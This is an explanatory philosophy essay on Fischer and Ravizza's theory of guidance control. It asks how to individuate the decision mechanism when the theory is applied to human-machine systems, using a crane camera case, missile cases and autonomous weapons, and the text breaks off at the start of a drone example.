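# What counts as the deciding mechanism when guidance control is applied to human-machine systems

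## Guidance control and the question of what the mechanism is

Guidance control is the kind of control over an action that a person needs in order to be morally responsible for it, according to the theory that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). A person has guidance control over an action when it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism, or decision mechanism, is whatever process actually leads to the action, most often ordinary deliberation. Fischer and Ravizza had individual people in mind, such as the drunk driver, the addict and the victim of brainwashing.

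Other philosophers have since applied their test to outcomes that people and machines produce together. Suppose a soldier approves a strike, but software picked out the target, engineers decided what the software would look for, and an army decided how much time the soldier would have. To ask whether the mechanism behind the strike responded to reasons, we first have to say which of these things belong to it. A narrow boundary includes only the human operator, while a wide one also includes software, designers or institutions. The choice of boundary can change who is judged to have had control.

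### Why the theory tests a mechanism

The theory grew out of an old worry that if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, then perhaps nobody could ever have done otherwise, and perhaps nobody is responsible for anything. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) responds by distinguishing regulative control, which is the power to do otherwise, from guidance control. A driver who steers a car to the right can have guidance control even if the car could have gone nowhere else. Suppose the steering has a hidden fault, so that any attempt to turn left would also send the car right. The driver wants to go right, steers right and never triggers the fault, so he guides the car exactly as he would guide a sound one. Fischer claims that responsibility requires only guidance control.

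The driver could at least have tried to turn left. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt devised examples in which the agent can't even try to do otherwise. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), Jones has resolved to shoot Smith. Black wants Jones to do it, and would prefer him to do it unprompted, but has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into shooting if he shows any sign of backing out. Jones never wavers, and he shoots Smith for his own reasons while Black does nothing. Black is called a counterfactual intervener because he would have forced the action if necessary, but didn't need to. Frankfurt concludes, and Fischer agrees, that Jones is responsible although he could not have done otherwise. Other philosophers still dispute this conclusion.

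Accepting the verdict is a problem for anyone who thinks that responsibility depends on responding to reasons, because Jones as a whole person, in his actual situation, does not respond to them. If he were given an excellent reason to spare Smith, he would begin to hesitate, Black would step in, and Smith would die anyway.

Fischer's solution is to test only the process that produced the action. Jones's own practical reasoning produced the shot, while Black's apparatus stood ready but contributed nothing. Fischer therefore keeps Jones's reasoning fixed, removes Black, and changes the reasons Jones faces. If Jones would have lowered the gun had Smith's small daughter walked into the room, the reasoning he acted on was responsive to reasons when he fired.

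The mechanism has to stay fixed during this exercise because the imagined cases are meant to reveal something about the actual sequence, the events that in fact led to the action, and not to describe options that Jones had. Similarly, a sugar cube that never leaves its bowl is soluble because it would dissolve in water. Replacing it with a pebble before testing it would show only whether the pebble is soluble. Black's intervention would be a replacement of this sort, because direct stimulation of the brain is, as Fischer puts it, "a different kind of mechanism" from ordinary deliberation.

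All this depends on being able to tell when the mechanism is the same, and Fischer says little about how to do that. He uses "mechanism" to mean roughly "way", does not want to treat it as a thing, and assumes that people have intuitions about at least the clear cases of same and different mechanisms. Critics object that this leaves mechanisms without a principle of individuation, a rule for what belongs to a mechanism and when two cases involve the same one. The intuition comes easily in the case of Jones and Black, since one process is a man thinking and the other is an outsider interfering with his brain.

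### How responsive the mechanism must be

The definition includes the word "moderately" because two simpler proposals failed. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper on the theory and autism, describes them with quotations from the 1998 book.

Strong reasons-responsiveness requires that, whenever the mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises the reason, chooses accordingly and acts on the choice. Making this a condition of responsibility would excuse too many people. A weak-willed shoplifter knows he should not steal and steals anyway. His mechanism is not strongly responsive, because he fails to act on a sufficient reason, but he is plainly responsible for the theft.

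Weak reasons-responsiveness requires only one possible case in which, with the mechanism held fixed, the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, sees it and acts on it. Too many people meet this condition. Suppose a shoplifter would resist his urge only if a teenager in the café next door were reading a certain novel, because he would take that as a reason not to steal. He would count as weakly reasons-responsive, but someone who can see a reason against theft only in that case does not seem to understand reasons against theft at all. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

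Fischer and Ravizza separate receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to choose and act on them, and set a stricter requirement for receptivity. The agent must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, which means seeing how they fit together, why one is stronger than another, and that if one reason is enough to stop him, a stronger one is too. A pilot who would turn back for a faulty gauge ought to see that an engine fire is also a reason to turn back. To check for the pattern, Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who puts actual and hypothetical cases to the agent. The agent's answers must make sense to the interviewer in light of the agent's own values and beliefs, and must be at least minimally grounded in reality. Some of the reasons in the pattern must be moral.

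Reactivity requires only one possible case, rather than a pattern of them, in which the same mechanism operates and the agent acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any.

The theory requires people to recognise reasons regularly, but not to act on them regularly. A person who recognises a reason in one freak case may have no grasp of reasons, so a single success is poor evidence of the ability to recognise them. But a person who grasps the reasons and ignores them is a familiar kind of wrongdoer, and requiring a regular record of acting on reasons would excuse people for being weak-willed.

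The reactivity condition has been criticized as too easy to meet. The philosopher Alfred Mele described Fred, an agoraphobic who has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, but who would run outside if the house were burning. This makes Fred reactive under the theory. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that he is therefore responsible for staying in, but add that he is not necessarily blameworthy. They want to distinguish him from people whose urges are literally irresistible. In a later reply, *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) was open to a stricter condition that would excuse Fred. Under the original condition, a machine operator who would overrule an automatic recommendation only in the most extreme emergency is reactive enough.

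### What makes a mechanism one's own

Responsiveness to reasons is not sufficient for guidance control. A hypnotist or a brain surgeon could secretly install in someone a way of deciding that responds well to reasons, and the victim's decisions would still not be his own. Fischer and Ravizza therefore also require ownership, meaning that the agent must have taken responsibility for the kind of mechanism from which he acts. People do this gradually, as part of their moral education, and because they take responsibility for a kind of mechanism, they do not have to do so again before each act.

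An agent takes responsibility by seeing himself as someone whose choices have effects in the world, and as a fair target for reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, because of how he exercises this agency. He must base both beliefs on appropriate evidence.

The least secure of these requirements is that one accept being a fair target. Mele's other character, Phil, has been convinced by philosophical argument that nobody is ever truly responsible, but otherwise behaves like a normal, decent adult. Under the theory as it stands, Phil is not responsible for what he does. Fischer and Ravizza defended that result in 2000. By 2006 Fischer was willing to consider dropping the requirement and thought the rest of the theory would hold without it.

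### From one person to people and machines

Guidance control came to be applied to machines through the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments were demanding "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase means human control that keeps people answerable for what an automated system does, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based one on guidance control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

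They acknowledge that Fischer and Ravizza were thinking primarily of "intra-personal" mechanisms, meaning those within an individual mind or brain. They then cite work in cognitive science and philosophy that treats the mind as extending beyond the brain, and propose that if autonomous systems count as part of the decision-making mechanisms through which people act, the conditions for guidance control may provide the basis for an account of meaningful human control. The rest of their argument depends on whether autonomous systems do count as part of those mechanisms.

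Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility for consequences already offered another way to include the outside world. It divides the route from agent to outcome into an inner path that ends in a bodily movement and an outer path from that movement to an event in the world. On this account, a car's brakes can greatly affect what the driver is responsible for without being part of how he decides. A system that selects targets or recommends a course of action is harder to place, because it produces its output before the operator moves.

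Under the wider supposition, responsiveness to reasons becomes *tracking*, which requires a decision-making system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if the belief would have varied with the fact. A targeting system should register children when, and only when, they are present, and it should act differently if the relevant people's moral reasons were different. Those people can include designers, legislators or others along the chain, as well as the operator.

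Ownership becomes *tracing*, which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects. The name recalls the case of a drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash traces back to an earlier decision to drink.

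Tracking and tracing are both necessary for meaningful human control, but they are looser than the conditions they replace in one respect. Ownership is a relation between a mechanism and the person who acts from it, whereas any suitable person in the chain can satisfy tracing. A system may therefore be under meaningful human control while the operator who pressed the button lacks guidance control over what happened. Finding that the system was under control does not by itself establish who is responsible.

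### A crane and a camera

In an invented case, a crane operator lowers loads into a yard she cannot see from the cab. A camera system monitors the drop zone, and her screen shows either "clear" or "person present". One afternoon the screen shows "clear", she lowers the load, and it hits a man who was standing there.

Did the lowering come from a mechanism that responds to reasons? Suppose there are 100 cases in which a person stands in the drop zone, which is a sufficient reason to wait. Suppose also that the operator always waits when she knows somebody is there, so reactivity is not in doubt. Only how often she learns of the person varies.

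| What the test holds fixed | Time allowed | Cases noticed, out of 100 | Pattern in what gets noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own judgement, with a direct view of the yard | The lift itself | 95 | Understandable: she misses people behind stacked pipes |
| Operator and screen as it is | The lift itself | 30 | None related to the danger |
| Operator, software and maker | The lift itself | 30 | None related to the danger |
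| Operator, software and maker | Months, until the maker has acted on near-miss reports | 90 | Understandable: the system misses people in thick fog |

If the mechanism includes only the operator, the screen is part of her circumstances. Her capacity to recognise reasons is intact, as the direct view shows, so the mechanism passes the test of reasons-responsiveness. She may still have an excuse, but it will be that she did not know the man was there, and Fischer treats knowledge as a component of responsibility separate from control.

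One could object that she had no direct view of the yard, and that looking at a yard and reading a screen are different ways of finding out whether it is empty. If so, the screen is part of the mechanism. Her powers of judgement are unchanged, but she now acts from a mechanism that detects 30 people in 100, and does so haphazardly. That mechanism is not responsive enough to reasons, so she lacked guidance control over the lift.

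Adding the maker makes no difference during a lift, because the maker cannot correct anything in those few seconds. The larger mechanism still notices the same 30. Over several months, operators can report near misses, the maker can revise the software, and the three together notice 90. But the earlier version was running when the man was in the yard. The test was also supposed to hold the mechanism fixed, and here the software changes between one imagined case and the next. A defender of the wide boundary has to say that the maker's practice of revising the software is part of what stays fixed.

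The figures illustrate receptivity but do not measure it, because the theory requires an understandable pattern and sets no rate. Suppose that the 30 people the screen registers were exactly those directly under the hook, and that the other 70 stood at the edge of the zone, where a load would miss them. The rate would be just as low, but the imagined interviewer could easily understand the pattern. A system that found 90 people and missed only those in grey overalls would be less receptive than its score suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a similar example, a classifier that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error by checking for snow in the background. They come closer to requiring a rate than Fischer and Ravizza do, because they accept that in practice people may have to set a threshold for a system's reliability.

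Full receptivity requires both noticing a person and recognizing that his presence matters more than finishing the job on time. In every row of the table, the operator has to make that judgment.

A score of 90 also doesn't settle whose mechanism it is. Suppose the maker's engineers know that the camera fails in fog but assume the operator is responsible for using the system safely. The operator accepts that others will blame her if somebody gets hurt, but she has had little training and overestimates the camera. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same arrangement with programmers and military commanders, and conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap, because no single person both appreciates the system's limits and expects to answer for its behaviour. On their account, the improved crane system could satisfy the tracking condition and still fall outside meaningful human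 control. If they dropped the requirement that a person accept being a fair target of blame, as Fischer is ready to do, the engineers' knowledge would be enough to close the gap.

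## Why mechanisms are hard to tell apart even within one person

It can be hard to say what counts as one mechanism even when one person decides alone. Philosophers were raising this difficulty nearly two decades before Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the theory to autonomous systems. In the crane case, people may disagree about whether to count the operator, the screen and the software company as one mechanism, but not only because they are separate things.

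The difficulty comes from the phrase *the same kind of mechanism* in the definitions of receptivity and reactivity, which Todd and Tognazzini (2008) set out clause by clause in *A Problem for Guidance Control*. Both depend on what the agent would recognise or do in other possible scenarios, but only those in which the same kind of mechanism operates.

Their example is someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. To find out whether the buyer's mechanism is receptive, we ask, among other things, whether she would have seen a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy. Presumably she would, but suppose she buys cheap tickets on impulse and stops to think only about large sums. Her response to the $5 million price is full evidence about the $50 purchase if impulse and reflection are both the mechanism of "deciding what to buy", but no evidence if they are different kinds of mechanism. We can't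 apply the theory until we choose between these descriptions, and critics raise the individuation objection, which is that the theory has no rule for choosing.

### Sorting by intuition

Fischer and Ravizza presuppose that each act has "an intuitively natural mechanism", which we pick out when we assess guidance control (quoted in Taylor 2016, *Remixed Responsibility*). They had to defend this approach in 2000, when the philosopher Michael Bratman asked how it applied to Judith, a peaceful woman who hits a friend because scientists have secretly implanted in her a strong but not irresistible desire to be violent. Fischer and Ravizza hold that she is not responsible, because the blow came from a "manipulation mechanism" for which she had never taken responsibility. Bratman pointed out that this mechanism could not simply be the motivational workings of the desire, nor could it be the earlier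 implanting.

In reply, Fischer and Ravizza conceded that they "do not have a well worked-out theory of mechanism individuation." They sort mechanisms in ways that seem intuitive and natural to them, and they try to be consistent. They ask readers to check whether they have succeeded and to judge the whole theory by the puzzles it resolves.

They say an agent need not know everything about where a mechanism's inputs come from or how it works inside. They also think it fairly clear that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning whose crucial inputs someone has implanted by direct manipulation, or whose inputs are manipulated electronically on the way. So the origin of an input can change the kind of mechanism, even if the reasoning that follows feels the same to the person doing it. They do not say which origins matter beyond such extreme cases.

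*Responsibility and Control* also formally excludes any mechanism whose description already entails the action. Suppose someone described Jones's mechanism as "the deliberation that ends with Jones shooting Smith". Jones shoots Smith in every scenario where that mechanism operates, so no change in his reasons could make a difference and he would automatically fail the test. Fischer and Ravizza call such a mechanism temporally extrinsic because whether it is operating now depends on what happens later.

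The restriction removes only the worst descriptions. "Deliberation", "deliberation while angry" and "deliberation while angry with Smith after two drinks" all leave open what Jones will do, and they could easily produce different verdicts. Looking for the mechanism in the brain would not help either. In a review of the book, the philosopher Michael McKenna argued that if a mechanism's fine neurological properties defined it, nobody could plausibly hold it fixed, because noticing a new reason would presumably alter some of those properties. Taylor answers that responsiveness to reasons is a large-scale property which we cannot reduce to microscopic ones without losing most of its meaning. That is a good reason not to sort mechanisms by their neurons, but we could still sort them in many ways by thoughts, motives and habits.

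### Brown and the drug Plezu

The best-known dispute about how to tell mechanisms apart concerns Brown, a character in the 1998 book who takes a very pleasurable drug called Plezu and wastes hours lounging on the sofa. Suppose that most reasons to stop would not move him, but a sufficiently strong one would give him "considerably more energy or focus", and he would then resist. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that a different mechanism operates when he resists, although the obvious description is that he makes up his mind in the same way but has a stronger reason.

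The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they draw this conclusion to protect their claim that reactivity is all of a piece, meaning that a mechanism that reacts to one sufficient reason can react to any. If Brown's usual mechanism produced his resistance, that mechanism would react only to strong reasons, and the claim would be false. If a different mechanism produced it, his usual mechanism has not reacted to anything, and the case does not contradict the claim. McKenna replies that they have no basis for reading the case this way, because a single mechanism could have a general capacity to react only to reasons of a certain strength.

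Fischer and Ravizza can't easily give up the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, because they want people to be responsible even if determinism is true. In a deterministic world, Brown would ignore the same reason every time if everything else were also the same. Any evidence that he could have reacted to it must therefore come from scenarios in which something is different, and in their test the reasons are different. McKenna and Paul Russell have both noticed the irony that an agent's reactions to other reasons are supposed to confirm that he had control when he ignored the reason for which we blame him. The claim connects those other reasons to the actual one. If some mechanisms react only to strong reasons, Brown's response to a strong reason doesn't show that he could have responded to a weaker one.

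McKenna seems to have the stronger argument, because thresholds like Brown's are common. The encyclopedia describes Matilda, who is enjoying a dance so much that she wouldn't stop for $100 but would for $1,000 or more. It counts her as responsive enough, and it would be odd to say that a second mechanism takes over somewhere between the two sums. Fischer and Ravizza could answer that Matilda simply gives more weight to more money, whereas Brown gets a burst of energy that he otherwise lacks. But strong reasons often do sharpen people's focus, and that effect could just as well be part of how one mechanism works.

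Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of other cases also counts against their view of Brown. Fred, the agoraphobic, would leave his house only for something like a raging fire. They say that his mechanism can therefore respond even to the reason he ignored, his daughter's wedding. They also accept that Judith, with her actual mechanism held fixed, would resist her violent urge if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. In both cases they keep the mechanism the same when the reason becomes very strong, but they say that Brown's changes. The only apparent basis for treating Brown differently is his burst of energy, and a fire would presumably give Fred one too.

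It would help to know whether Brown is an addict. The encyclopedia describes him as addicted, but Taylor describes Plezu as non-addictive. An addiction would give some independent reason to think that an unusual process usually drives Brown, and that something else has to override it when he resists. If Plezu is merely very pleasant, he looks more like Matilda.

In 2006, Fischer made the second mechanism less necessary by suggesting that there might be "spheres of responsiveness", and that reacting to the most drastic reasons, which belong to the outer spheres, would not necessarily show enough responsiveness for responsibility. Brown could then act from the same mechanism throughout and still not be responsive enough, because only extreme reasons move him. Fischer admitted that it might not be easy to say where the borders lie. He thought the suggestion was consistent with the claim that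 reactivity is all of a piece, since someone who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult in a particular context. Todd and Tognazzini report that commentators have widely criticised this claim, and that Fischer believes the fundamentals of the theory could survive without it. Without the claim, he would not need to give Brown two mechanisms, but he would still have to hold Brown's mechanism fixed to say which scenarios belong in any of the spheres.

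### The generality problem

Epistemologists have a similar difficulty with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs. Suppose an expert birdwatcher glimpses a hawk at dusk and believes it is a hawk. We could describe the process that produced her belief as eyesight, which is fairly reliable, as eyesight in poor light, which is less reliable, or as an expert's eyesight for hawks in poor light, which may be very reliable. All three descriptions fit the same event, so we can't say how reliable the process was until we choose one. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman gave its best-known statement in 1998, arguing that reliabilists had no principled way to choose.

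Adding numbers to Brown's case shows the same effect. Suppose there are ten possible reasons for him to refuse Plezu, ranked from weakest to strongest. Each is sufficient, and he recognises all of them, but he would act only on the two strongest. He actually ignored the fourth. If we hold fixed "Brown's practical reasoning", the mechanism operates in all ten cases and he refuses in two. One refusal is enough to make the mechanism reactive, and if a mechanism that reacts to one sufficient reason can react to any, it could have reacted to the fourth. If we hold fixed "Brown's practical reasoning without extra energy", the mechanism operates in only eight cases and he refuses in none of them, so it isn't reactive and Brown is not responsible for taking the drug. Neither description entails that he takes it, so the restriction on temporally extrinsic mechanisms excludes neither.

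The two theories differ in how a broader description can change the verdict. Describing the birdwatcher's process more broadly can make it more or less reliable, because reliability is the proportion of cases in which the process succeeds. Reactivity requires only one successful case. Since a broader description of a mechanism keeps all the old cases and adds new ones, it can make an unreactive mechanism reactive but cannot make a reactive one unreactive. Anyone who wants to hold Brown responsible therefore has an incentive to describe his mechanism broadly. Receptivity limits this somewhat, because the added cases may break the understandable pattern it requires.

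In a human-machine system, adding a part to the mechanism usually makes its description more specific, because the added part must also stay fixed. When we held only the crane operator's judgement fixed, we could imagine her with a direct view of the yard. Once we included the screen in the mechanism, we had to keep it as it was, and the number of people she noticed fell from 95 to 30. Including more parts makes the test easier to pass only if we describe them loosely enough that they can change between cases, as the maker's software does.

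A theorist who may choose descriptions freely can escape counterexamples too easily. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he cannot recognise yours. If this pattern is understandable, the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not see the reason against it. If the pattern is not understandable, the theory implies that he isn't responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he sees that her pain is a reason not to. One could avoid both results by giving Tony one mechanism for dealing with you and another for dealing with everybody else. He would then be responsible for slapping Jessica but not for slapping you, as most people would expect. But the only reason to divide him this way is to get the expected answers, so the theory would no longer explain them.

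### Fixing the motive

Ishtiyaque Haji, who defends a similar theory of responsibility, says more precisely what has to stay fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he fixes the desire that directly leads to the action and the agent's evaluative scheme, roughly the values by which the agent judges what to do. The desire stays the same as long as its motivational base, the positive and negative elements that give it its strength, stays the same.

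A severe addict's desire for a drug has such a powerful base that only certain reasons, such as fear of immediate death, would overcome it. Haji can therefore say that the addict acts from a different sort of mechanism than an ordinary person, and that this mechanism is not reactive enough for him to act freely. Fischer and Ravizza want the same verdict, but they distinguish the mechanism Brown acts from when he gives in from the one he acts from when he resists, while Haji distinguishes the addict's mechanism from the ordinary person's. Haji's addict has a single mechanism that reacts only to very strong reasons, which is the possibility that McKenna said nobody had ruled out. The encyclopedia suggests that Fischer and Ravizza could accept Haji's account as a friendly amendment, but they would then have to stop treating one reaction as proof of a capacity to react to any reason.

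Haji's criterion can also be hard to apply. Suppose the price of Plezu goes up and Brown wants it less. If his reluctance to pay belongs to the base of his desire, then the base has changed, and we are no longer testing the same mechanism. Any new reason that affected him would then produce a new mechanism, so we could never test whether the original mechanism responds to reasons. To avoid this, Haji would have to treat the reluctance as a separate desire competing with the old one, but it isn't always clear which description is right.

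The account at least allows the agent's beliefs to vary. Haji has suggested testing an agent with the same reason but different background beliefs, and McKenna makes a very similar point in *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2005). For example, we could ask what Brown would do at the actual price of Plezu if he believed his rent was due tomorrow. This gives evidence about the reason he actually ignored, without assuming that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any other.

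Haji also does not need a special manipulation mechanism for cases like Judith's. He holds that a mechanism that responds to reasons is enough for control, and he handles implanted values through a separate requirement that the agent's evaluative scheme be authentically her own.

The drawback is that the account applies only to things with desires and values, and the crane's camera has neither. The image on the screen changes what the operator believes, but Haji allows beliefs to vary while the mechanism stays the same, so on his account the screen is not part of the mechanism. Someone might propose that a targeting program's objective, the quantity it is built to maximise, plays the part of a desire, but would have to argue for this separately.

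In *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms*, Steadman (2012) also sorts mechanisms by motivation, using a common-sense account of the kinds that matter for responsibility. He adds a condition, regular reasons-responsiveness, that is much stronger than Fischer and Ravizza's, and argues that the two changes together answer several counterexamples. Under the stronger condition, somewhat less would depend on how mechanisms are individuated, since Brown's rare success would no longer be enough to show that a mechanism is suitably responsive. But people have had a long time to sort human motives into common-sense kinds such as habit, impulse and deliberation, and they have no comparable set of kinds for an operator working with a classifier.

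### Repairs that do not depend on desires

In a note to his 2005 paper, McKenna suggests that we decide whether two mechanisms are the same by using the scheme that morally competent people use to interpret one another's actions, and in particular to see what quality of will an action shows, meaning the regard or disregard for others that a person expresses in acting. On this approach, we would count Brown's giving in and his resisting as products of the same kind of mechanism if competent interpreters would understand them in the same terms. They probably would, because a man who won't give up a pleasure to save money, but will give it up to save his life, is easy to understand.

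This standard could apply to a mechanism with non-human parts. A camera expresses no regard for anybody, but the people who install it, rely on it or ignore its faults do, and interpreters can ask whether the whole arrangement makes sense as an expression of those people's attitudes. The standard risks being circular, because competent interpreters already have views about who is to blame, and those views are likely to affect which processes they see as the same. They might excuse an operator because the screen was part of how she decided, but count the screen as part of how she decided because they want to excuse her. The theory would then not have helped them judge whether she was responsible.

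Taylor proposes that a mechanism is an instance of an agent's general power to respond to reasons. Jones exercises this power when he deliberates about shooting Smith. Anything Black would have installed in him is not an exercise of it, so it counts as a different mechanism. The proposal distinguishes Jones's deliberation from Black's intervention without referring to brains or desires, but it is less helpful in Brown's case, because his weakness and resistance both look like exercises of one power. Taylor also requires the power to be a proper part of the agent. Software could therefore belong to the mechanism only if we had already decided that it was part of the agent, and whether it is part of the agent is the question that the wide boundary raises.

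Carl Ginet suggested that Fischer could avoid the problem by not talking about mechanisms. We would instead ask whether the agent, as he actually was at the time, would have recognised and acted on a suitable pattern of reasons. In Frankfurt's example, Jones actually had all his usual dispositions and would have lost them only if Black had stepped in.

Fischer called this a subtle and suggestive idea but doubted that it would escape the difficulty. To use it, we would need to tell the actual Jones apart from the altered versions of him in other scenarios, which again requires criteria of individuation. For example, a Brown with more energy and focus could count as Brown as he actually was, responding to a stronger reason, or as Brown in an altered condition. Fischer maintained that the difficulties about individuation were neither insuperable nor fatal to his theory, but his reply to Ginet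 shows only that a rival theory has them too.

Ginet's wording does not mention desires, so an investigator could just as well ask how the crane system, as it was when the load came down, would have responded. The investigator would first have to decide whether that system was only the operator and her screen or also included the engineers who would have corrected the software if somebody had told them about the near misses.

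## First view: the mechanism lies within the human operator

On the narrow view, the decision mechanism in the crane case is the operator's practical reasoning, and the screen and the winch lie outside it. Fischer and Ravizza's examples fit this reading best, because the mechanism in them is always one person's. Their account of responsibility for consequences also allows for machines outside the mechanism.

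### From the movement to the event

In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) try to explain why people are responsible for some outcomes they could not have prevented but not for others. In one of their cases, Elizabeth has already launched a missile at Washington. Joan has a weapon that can deflect it, but she is too close to the city to make the missile miss it altogether, so she sends it to a less populated district. Joan may well be responsible for the missile hitting that district rather than another, but she does not seem responsible for it hitting Washington.

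In *Responsibility in Context*, Whittle (2017) describes a different missile case, from the 1998 book. Elizabeth launches a missile that devastates a city, and if she hadn't, Carla would have launched one with the same consequences. Like Joan, Elizabeth could not have saved the city, yet intuitively she is responsible for its destruction.

Simpler theories each get one of these cases wrong. Peter van Inwagen holds that people are responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it, which would excuse Elizabeth. Robert Heinaman holds that they are responsible if they knowingly and intentionally do something that at least partly explains it. Fischer and Ravizza object that this would make Joan responsible for the bombing of Washington.

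Their alternative is to test both the inner path to the bodily movement and the outer path from it to the event. Suppose a person does A from a mechanism of kind M, and A causes a consequence C through a process of kind P. The whole sequence is responsive if there is some other action, A*, such that:

- in some possible scenario M operates, the person has a reason to do A*, and she does it; and
- C would not occur if she did A*, a process of kind P followed, and no new triggering event occurred.

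A triggering event is one that would start a chain of events leading to C. Carla's launch would have been a triggering event, but it never happened, so we leave it out, and the city survives if Elizabeth does not launch. In Joan's case, Elizabeth did launch, so we keep her launch, and the missile hits Washington whatever Joan does. The outer path is therefore not sensitive to Joan's action, even though her reasoning works properly.

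Suppose an officer chooses a building and presses a button, and a computer steers a missile to it. We can ask whether her reasoning was responsive to reasons, and then whether the building would have survived if she had not pressed the button. The computer may make thousands of course corrections without being part of how she decided. If the computer had launched the missile by itself and left her only a choice between two districts, she would be in Joan's position. She has different amounts of control over the outcome in the two cases, but her decision mechanism is the same.

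The test also doesn't depend on whether the other contributors are people. Fischer and Ravizza's triggering events include natural events as well as actions, so an automatic launcher could replace Carla.

Drawing the boundary narrowly around the operator does not excuse the engineers. An engineer who writes a faulty rule acts from her own reasoning, and the outer path from her keystrokes to the accident runs through the software, the screen and the operator. We can assess the engineer, the operator and the commander separately, without combining them into one mechanism. However, Fischer and Ravizza do not work out how the test applies when an outer path includes other people's actions, and they leave aside most questions of joint responsibility.

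Fischer and Ravizza discuss two assassins, Charlie and Betty, who shoot a president at the same moment without knowing about each other. Either bullet would have been fatal, so neither assassin could have saved the president by not shooting. They think each assassin is at least partly responsible, and suggest that we "bracket" Betty's shot when we test Charlie's, and vice versa.

Committees are a harder case. Suppose nine reviewers vote on whether to release the crane's software, five yes votes are enough, and seven reviewers vote yes. If one of the seven had voted no, the other six votes would still have been enough to release it. If we bracket all the votes except hers, her vote alone is not enough. Her vote is decisive only if we bracket exactly two of the other six yes votes, and Fischer and Ravizza give no rule for doing that.

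Brown, in *Moral Responsibility and Jointly Determined Consequences*, argues that Fischer and Ravizza's account fails in ordinary cases of this sort. Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, adds that partial responsibility for outcomes needs further development, which even their account does not supply. This is a gap in a method that assesses people one at a time. But if we treated the nine reviewers as one mechanism, we still would not know how responsible each of them is.

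### Whose mechanism it is

The ownership condition seems to support the narrow view more directly. A camera cannot see itself as an agent or as a fair target of resentment, so only a person can take responsibility for a mechanism. A defender of the narrow view may add that nobody can take responsibility for a mechanism without knowing how it works, and that few operators know how their software works.

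That added premise is too strong. Fischer's 2006 list of the beliefs that people acquire in taking responsibility includes none about how the mechanism works. If ownership required such beliefs, nobody would own even her ordinary deliberation, because nobody knows in detail how her brain produces a decision.

Only a person can take responsibility, so the mechanism's owner must be a person. But it doesn't follow that the whole mechanism must be inside her. Neurons can't take responsibility either, and they are part of how people decide.

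A better argument starts from the fact that people take responsibility for a mechanism gradually. Suppose that on her first day with a new targeting program, an operator uses it to kill a personal enemy. If her mechanism now includes the program, it is arguably a new kind of mechanism for which she has not yet taken responsibility. She would then lack guidance control over a murder that she planned and carried out. On the narrow view, she acted from the same practical reasoning as before and used the program as a weapon.

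This argument is persuasive for Monday's operator but weaker for a pilot who has flown with the same autopilot for twenty years. The pilot has seen the results of flying with it and has come to expect praise and blame for them. So the ownership condition gives a reason not to count a machine as part of someone's mechanism merely because she uses it, but it does not exclude every machine.

Ownership also helps the narrow view explain why some operators have an excuse. In their replies of 2000, Fischer and Ravizza describe a sailor who knows his rudder broke through no fault of his own, and so becomes "passive" about where his boat goes. An operator who knows the system ignores her refusals could be passive in the same way. Under a related condition in the 1992 account, a person is not responsible for an outcome if she brings it about solely because she believes she cannot prevent it. Both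 excuses depend on how the operator sees her own action, and neither requires counting the machine as part of her.

### A human decision close in time

Some writers on autonomous weapons have a practical reason to want an identifiable human decider. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell think meaningful human control always requires an operator who takes a "near-time decision" to initiate each attack. To enforce such a rule, a court or an army must be able to find the person who took the decision and ask what she knew and why she went ahead. This is easier if the mechanism is one person's reasoning at a particular time than if it also includes software that engineers wrote years earlier.

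The demand presupposes a decider but does not settle what belongs to her mechanism. We can easily identify the crane operator whether or not we count her screen as part of it. The narrow view also allows the decider to be distant in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast Asaro and O'Connell with Roorda, who thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures can preserve human control through correct planning and choice of weapons. If he is right, the important decisions may come well before the attack, but humans still make them, and each planner can have a narrow mechanism of her own.

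Acting close in time to the attack is also not enough for guidance control. The military analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre imagine an operator whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on." Her movement starts the attack, but if the mechanism is the reflex, it does not respond to reasons, and she fails the test for guidance control even with the narrowest boundary around the mechanism. A rule that required only that a human press the button could therefore lead investigators to blame an operator who had little control.

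### When the machine selects the target

So far the machine has only carried out what a person decided. Suppose instead that an officer launches a drone over a road with ten vehicles on it, and the drone's software selects one of them, a school bus, and destroys it.

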